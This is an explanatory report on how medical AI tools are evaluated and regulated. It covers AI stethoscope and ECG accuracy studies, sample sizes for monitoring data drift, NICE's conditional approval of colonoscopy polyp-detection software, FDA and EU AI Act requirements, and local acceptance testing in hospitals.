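A second stethoscope study from 2026 avoided the problem of low use because trained coordinators examined all 357 patients. Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, reports that the AI detected 92.3% of cases of audible valve disease (12 of only 13), compared with 46.2% (6 of 13) for doctors with an ordinary stethoscope. The AI's specificity was 86.9%, against 95.6% for the ordinary stethoscope, which would mean about 45 false alarms instead of 15 among the other 344 patients. Several of the researchers had worked for the manufacturer, and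 the study did not test how well GPs would do with the device themselves.

### Monitoring for drift

A trial tests one version of the software over one period, but hospitals later replace machines and treat different patients. Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the data after a hospital starts using a model. Hospitals can monitor drift by comparing recent inputs with the training data, using statistical tests that don't require diagnoses.

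The simplest test compares averages. Suppose a hospital tracks one feature of its ECGs, such as the height of the QRS complex, and the training set is large enough for the original average to be known precisely. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of δ standard deviations, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the hospital needs about

n = 7.84/δ²

new ECGs. The table compares this with other things a hospital might monitor at the same levels of power and risk. It takes its starting values from Carter and colleagues' study, where the product flagged 22% of patients and had a sensitivity of about 85%.

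| What changes | New cases needed | Diagnoses needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A feature's average, by half a standard deviation | 31 | No |
| A feature's average, by a tenth of a standard deviation | 784 | No |
| The share of ECGs flagged, from 22% to 25% | About 1,500 | No |
| Sensitivity, from 85% to 75% | About 113 people with the condition | Yes |

If a new machine changes the signal strongly, the hospital could notice within a day. A fall in sensitivity takes much longer to confirm, because the hospital would need to scan patients, including those the model had cleared, to find 113 with a low ejection fraction. That would take about 1,400 scans if 7.9% of patients have the condition and about 5,700 if 2% do.

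The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions, so it can detect changes that comparing averages misses, such as a wider spread around the same average. It finds the largest gap, across all values, between the share of training cases below a value and the share of new cases below it. With a very large training set and n new cases, the test flags a difference at the 5% level when this gap exceeds about 1.36/√n, which is 0.136 for 100 new cases and 0.043 for 1,000. If 60% of the training ECGs but only 50% of the new ones scored below 0.2, the gap would be at least 0.10, and about 320 new ECGs would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

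These calculations assume that cases are independent. Thousands of frames from one colonoscopy show the same bowel through the same endoscope, so they count as little more than one case. A hospital that tested one feature every week at the 5% level would also expect two or three false alarms a year. If it tested all 384 numbers that Shor and colleagues' network calculates for each frame, it would expect about 19 false alarms each week, unless it made each test much stricter.

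Monitoring the average of an ECG feature can miss a rare group of patients. If 2% of new patients have a condition absent from the training data, and the feature is two standard deviations higher in them, the overall average rises by only 0.04 standard deviations. Detecting that change takes about 4,900 ECGs. About 98 of these would come from patients with the condition, and the model may already have misread many of those 98.

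An alarm means the data have changed, but the model may still be accurate, as Shor and colleagues' detector seemed to be on the Japanese dye footage. A sensible response to an alarm is to have experts label a sample of recent cases and measure the model's error on them.

Comparing inputs cannot detect pure concept shift, such as a change in which polyps a pathology laboratory reports as SSLs. Hospitals also need to compare some of the software's answers with later diagnoses.

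They could monitor doctors' unassisted performance in the same way, but this too takes many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in ADR from 28.4% to 22.4%, as in Poland, a hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI in each period. A doctor who performed 300 of these a year would need almost three years for each period.

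## What regulators and health bodies require as proof

Regulators decide whether a company may sell a medical device, and health bodies decide whether to pay for it. Both have to judge AI tools using evidence that leaves out many of the patients doctors might use them on.

### NICE's decision on polyp software

NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) allows the NHS to use six CADe tools for four years while their makers gather more evidence: CADDIE, CAD EYE, ENDO-AID, EndoScreener, GI Genius and MAGENTIQ-COLO. This excludes use in people with diagnosed inflammatory bowel disease (IBD) or Lynch syndrome, for whom NICE wants more research first. NICE restricts CADx to research for all patients.

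NICE's outside assessors reviewed 70 studies, most of them randomised trials. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) rose with all ten tools they considered, but the rise was not statistically significant for Argus, Discovery and EMIS. NICE allowed ENDOANGEL only in research because it could not estimate the tool's value for money without a price. Digital Health's *NICE recommends AI tools that spot bowel cancer warnings earlier* reports that CADDIE was in the same position in the November 2025 draft, which allowed only five tools. NICE added CADDIE after its maker supplied prices, so the list of permitted tools is a poor guide to which are most robust.

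The committee accepted that the six tools raise the ADR but doubted that this would prevent many cancers. In the pooled trials, doctors found more advanced adenomas and sessile serrated lesions (SSLs) with the software, but the increase was not statistically significant for any product. One clinical expert estimated that less than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm become cancer.

In NICE's *Draft Guidance Collated Comments*, the Joint Advisory Group for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (JAG), which accredits endoscopy units, gave another reason for doubt. The research linking a high adenoma detection rate (ADR) to fewer later cancers predates AI, and a doctor with a high ADR usually inspects more of the bowel lining. Software cannot find a polyp or a cancer in parts of the lining that the doctor's camera does not show.

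NICE also found little information about false alarms. Studies usually defined a false alarm as a disagreement between the software and the doctor, so if the software correctly marked a polyp and the doctor wrongly dismissed it, that would count as a false alarm.

Medtronic argued that nine trials of GI Genius with 10,913 participants justified full approval, and pointed out that NICE had approved AI for stroke on weaker evidence. NICE replied that it has no fixed threshold and that more trials of overall adenoma detection rate would not settle whether the software reduces cancer. NICE's position seems right, although it leaves companies unsure how much proof is enough. A year earlier, the American Gastroenterological Association had looked at computer-aided detection and made no recommendation for or against it, citing "very low certainty of evidence", according to Healio's *AGA stuck in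 neutral on AI-assisted colonoscopy guidance; ‘close tradeoff’ of cost/benefit* (2025).

The evidence on computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) was weaker still. Some studies tested the software without a doctor, and some counted only the polyps it classified with high confidence. Clinical experts also objected that some tools label sessile serrated lesions (SSLs) as unimportant.

Medtronic asked NICE to allow its CADx under monitoring, at least for tiny polyps near the end of the bowel. In one study it cited, when trainees using the software judged such a polyp harmless, they were right 90.2% of the time, so about one in ten of the polyps they would have left in place was precancerous. By comparison, calling every such polyp harmless would be right only 65–70% of the time, since Medtronic says that 30–35% are adenomas.

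### The patients NICE excluded

Most trials left out people with IBD or Lynch syndrome, and NICE could not tell whether the training data included them. NICE's *Equality Impact Assessment* says companies did not consistently report the age, sex or ethnicity of the people in their training data. One company told the committee that its data came from North America, Europe and Asia, but Khattak and colleagues' ECG experiments showed that such a statement guarantees little.

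The case for caution is strong in IBD, because inflammation changes both the bowel lining and the lesions. JAG agreed that doctors should not rely on ordinary CADe in patients with IBD, but thought software trained for IBD could be especially useful.

NICE was less concerned about familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition in which many polyps grow in the bowel. Most trials also excluded patients with this condition, but clinical experts expected the software to work for them because their polyps look like other patients' polyps. JAG made the same argument for Lynch syndrome and asked NICE to separate it from IBD. NICE refused because only two studies had focused on Lynch syndrome, and they were too limited to support a conclusion.

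These decisions are hard to reconcile, because if a polyp's ordinary appearance is good enough evidence for polyposis, it should also be good enough for Lynch syndrome. At least one manufacturer is more cautious than NICE about polyposis. NICE's *Artificial intelligence software to help detect and characterise colorectal polyps* (2025) records that NEC excludes both polyposis and ulcerative colitis from the intended use of WISE VISION, which NICE initially considered but did not include in its final ten products.

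For everyone else, the committee found no clear evidence that the tools work less well in some populations. The UK National Screening Committee objected that NICE's own assessors had called the subgroup comparisons exploratory and seriously limited. NICE kept the wording, which is literally true, but comparisons this weak could easily miss a real difference.

### What companies must collect

NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2026) lists the evidence that the committee will need before it can recommend routine use:

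- the ADR by type and size of polyp
- the rate of bowel cancer after colonoscopy
- the effect on later care, such as follow-up examinations and laboratory tests.

Each company should ideally run its software on recorded colonoscopies and compare the results with a doctor's and with a reference standard. The company should record each patient's age, sex and ethnicity, the doctor's accreditation, and whether the software could process the video correctly. The plan also proposes comparing patients examined with the software to earlier patients examined without it. NICE will check progress every year and can withdraw its guidance if the data are late or unlikely to answer the questions.

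The question about cancer will be the hardest to answer. Suppose 0.2% of people are diagnosed with bowel cancer in the three years after a colonoscopy, and the software lowers this by 14%, the reduction estimated earlier from the Veterans study. A study would need about 370,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. England's screening programme refers roughly 83,000 people a year for more tests. Clinical advisers want three years of follow-up, which leaves one of the four years for recruiting patients. Even if it includes patients with symptoms, one company is unlikely to recruit that many people.

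Comparing patients with earlier ones could also mislead, because England is lowering its stool-test threshold until March 2028. Later patients will be less likely to have cancer, so cancers after colonoscopy could become rarer even if the software had no effect. A comparison group from the same years would avoid this problem.

The UK National Screening Committee also asked how the studies would handle software that changes during the four years. NICE answered that the National Endoscopy Database records the version used, so researchers can account for it. They would then have fewer patients for each version.

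The plan's data lists do not include false alarms, the model of endoscope or how clean the bowel was, so the studies may show little about how the AI performs on unfamiliar images. The plan also covers only patients in whom NICE already allows the AI to be used. Evidence on people with IBD or Lynch syndrome will have to come from separate research, such as two studies of CAD EYE in people with Lynch syndrome that were under way when NICE published the plan.

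### What the US Food and Drug Administration asks for

The FDA (2023) placed polyp-detection software in class II, its middle risk category, and attached special controls. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA records, the label must warn doctors not to rely too much on the software and must summarise tests of it alone and in clinical use. Later products usually need only show that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

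In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends test data from several sites, separate results for important groups of patients, and a plan for monitoring performance in use. The recommendations are not binding, so a company can propose another way to show that its device is safe and effective.

Companies can also submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a model and how the company will test them. If the FDA agrees, the company can make those changes without a new application. Anumana's updated low-ejection-fraction algorithm has such a plan, according to the July 2025 record for *ECG-AI Low Ejection Fraction (LEF) 12-Lead algorithm (1010)*. The version of GI Genius cleared in July 2024 did not have one, according to the FDA.

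Public summaries of cleared devices give hospitals some idea of what a model learned from.

| | GI Genius | Anumana's AI-ECG, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Videos from a trial of dye tablets | ECGs from Mayo Clinic patients |
| Data for the main test of the software alone | Videos from the same trial | ECGs from four other American sites |
| Notable exclusions | IBD, past bowel cancer, earlier bowel surgery | ECGs with a pacemaker driving the heartbeat |

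Innolitics reports that the dye-tablet trial supplied 725 videos of colonoscopies with dye and 480 without. Even if no patient appeared in both training and testing, the videos came from the same study, so the test could not show how well GI Genius would work elsewhere. The trials in England and the American veterans' hospitals have since provided that evidence. The dye-tablet trial enrolled people aged 40 to 80, so it included no one in their twenties or thirties, when people with Lynch syndrome often start regular colonoscopies.

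Carter and colleagues published Anumana's four-site test, in which the product needed a sensitivity and a specificity above 80% to pass. According to Innolitics' *Low Ejection Fraction AI-ECG Algorithm*, the development data came from 93,722 Mayo patients, half of whom were used for training. Innolitics says these patients, like those in the four-site test, had all had an ultrasound scan around the time of their ECG, so neither dataset represents people without symptoms in a general practice.

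The public summary for Anumana's 2025 update lacks detailed results and sample sizes, according to Innolitics. A hospital therefore cannot tell from the summary whether the new version does as well as the old one, and experiments by D'Amour and colleagues suggest the hospital should not assume that it does.

A device can also meet an overall pass mark while performing poorly on a rare group. Innolitics' *CADDIE* lists a sensitivity of 98.27% on 750 polyps, well above the required 80%. In a hypothetical case where 75 of those polyps were SSLs and CADDIE missed them all, it could still have passed with 88%.

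Test data can be more varied than training data. Tempus ECG-Low EF, a rival to Anumana's product, was trained on 930,689 ECGs, 97% of them from White patients, according to Innolitics' *Tempus ECG-Low EF*. It was tested on more than 15,000 ECGs from four American sites, 14% of them from Black patients and 2% from Asian patients. If 8% of each group had a low ejection fraction, the test would include about 170 Black patients with the condition, enough to measure sensitivity to within about 5 percentage points, but only about 24 Asian patients with it, which would widen the margin to about 14 points.

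### European and British rules

The EU's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Devices in class IIa and above generally need this assessment. In 2024 NICE listed ENDO-AID, Discovery and MAGENTIQ-COLO as class I devices, which manufacturers usually certify themselves, but its 2026 guidance lists all three as class IIa.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose throughout their lifetime. They must cope as well as possible with errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and developers can use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this. The instructions must state how accurate the system is. The article also covers deliberate attacks, including inputs designed to cause a mistake. But it sets no minimum sensitivity and does not specify how large a change in endoscopes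 or patients a tool must tolerate.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed this duty for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers must still meet the EU's medical device rules, which require clinical evidence and monitoring after sale.

The UK has no equivalent AI law. Its medicines regulator, the MHRA, regulates diagnostic AI under its general rules for medical devices. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties under these rules to monitor devices in use in Great Britain and report serious incidents. In 2021 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada agreed ten non-binding principles for medical AI, including keeping test data independent of training data and using data that represent the intended patients.

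NICE tells hospitals to report problems with devices to the MHRA. This should work for software that freezes or delays the video. A missed polyp is harder to report, because it may go unnoticed until the patient develops cancer.

### Trying a tool on local cases

A hospital can look for such failures through local acceptance testing before it starts using a tool. It runs the software on its own past cases, including some chosen for their difficulty, and compares the output with the known diagnoses.

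Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues tried this in 2022 at a group of community hospitals in Ontario, as *The Challenge Dataset* describes. They were considering software that would put abnormal chest X-rays at the front of the queue. They defined how they would use it, listed difficult kinds of case, calculated how many images of each they needed, collected and labelled the images, and ran the software on them. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes.

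| Images | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test | – | 95.9% |
| Recent, unselected X-rays | 250 | 75.2% |
| Critical findings | 40 | 52.5% |
| Unusual findings | 20 | 50% |
| X-rays with a single abnormality | 20 | 50% |

The software and three comparison models all missed an obvious case of air trapped in the centre of the chest, which can need emergency surgery.

Part of the gap between the developer's figure and the hospital's may come from how the hospital defined an abnormality. The software checked for ten kinds of finding in the lungs and chest, but the hospital's difficult cases included problems outside that list. The lower figure was still the relevant one for a hospital that planned to use the software to sort all its X-rays.

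Estimates from the small groups are rough. Finding 10 of 20 unusual cases is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 27% to 73%. But even 73% is far below 95.9%, so 20 images were enough to reveal a serious problem.

The whole set had 410 images, about 1% of the hospitals' yearly total, and staff could have collected 96% of them within a year. A similar polyp test could include flat lesions, SSLs and poorly cleaned bowels, and an AI-ECG test could include atrial fibrillation and bundle branch block. Sanayei and colleagues calculate that a hospital expecting 95% sensitivity needs 37 positive cases of each kind to rule out a value below 80%. If SSLs are 5–10% of lesions, the hospital would have to go through 370 to 740 lesions to collect 37.

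For colonoscopy, experts would also have to search some of the stored videos again for polyps that the hospital's doctors missed.

### Excluding patients or monitoring them

Some patients with IBD or Lynch syndrome might benefit from CADe, but NICE excludes them. NICE notes in its equality assessment that people with IBD are over-represented among those who develop cancer after a colonoscopy, which suggests that doctors need more help when examining them. The doctor still examines the bowel, so CADe could add detections without removing a safeguard. Excluding these patients also means that routine use produces no data about them.

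The main argument for exclusion is that doctors may search less carefully when the software is on. Suppose a doctor working alone finds a share d of lesions, and this falls to d′ with the software on. If the software marks a share s of the lesions that the doctor then misses, and the doctor accepts every correct mark, together they find

d′ + (1 − d′) × s.

If d is 74%, roughly what general endoscopists achieved on the IBD clips, and s is 60%, the software helps unless the doctor's own sensitivity falls below 35%. If s is only 20%, a fall to 67.5% cancels the benefit. Nobody knows s for ordinary CADe in IBD. The Mayo Clinic's original detector found 82% of dysplastic lesions, but doctors had already found those lesions, and the ones they miss may be harder for software too.

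Monitoring might not reveal harm in time, because a lesion that both the doctor and the software miss may go unnoticed for years. Relying on monitoring is riskier for software that classifies polyps (CADx) than for software that detects them (CADe), because the laboratory cannot correct a wrong label on a polyp that the doctor leaves in place.

Hospitals could gather evidence on CADe without exposing patients to these risks. FORE AI, a British study in NICE's plan, records colonoscopies and runs CADDIE on the video afterwards, so the software cannot affect the examination. Hospitals could do the same for people with IBD or Lynch syndrome. If the software marked many lesions that the doctor had missed, a monitored trial in those patients would be easier to justify. There is already a reasonable case for starting one in Lynch syndrome, where the polyps look ordinary.
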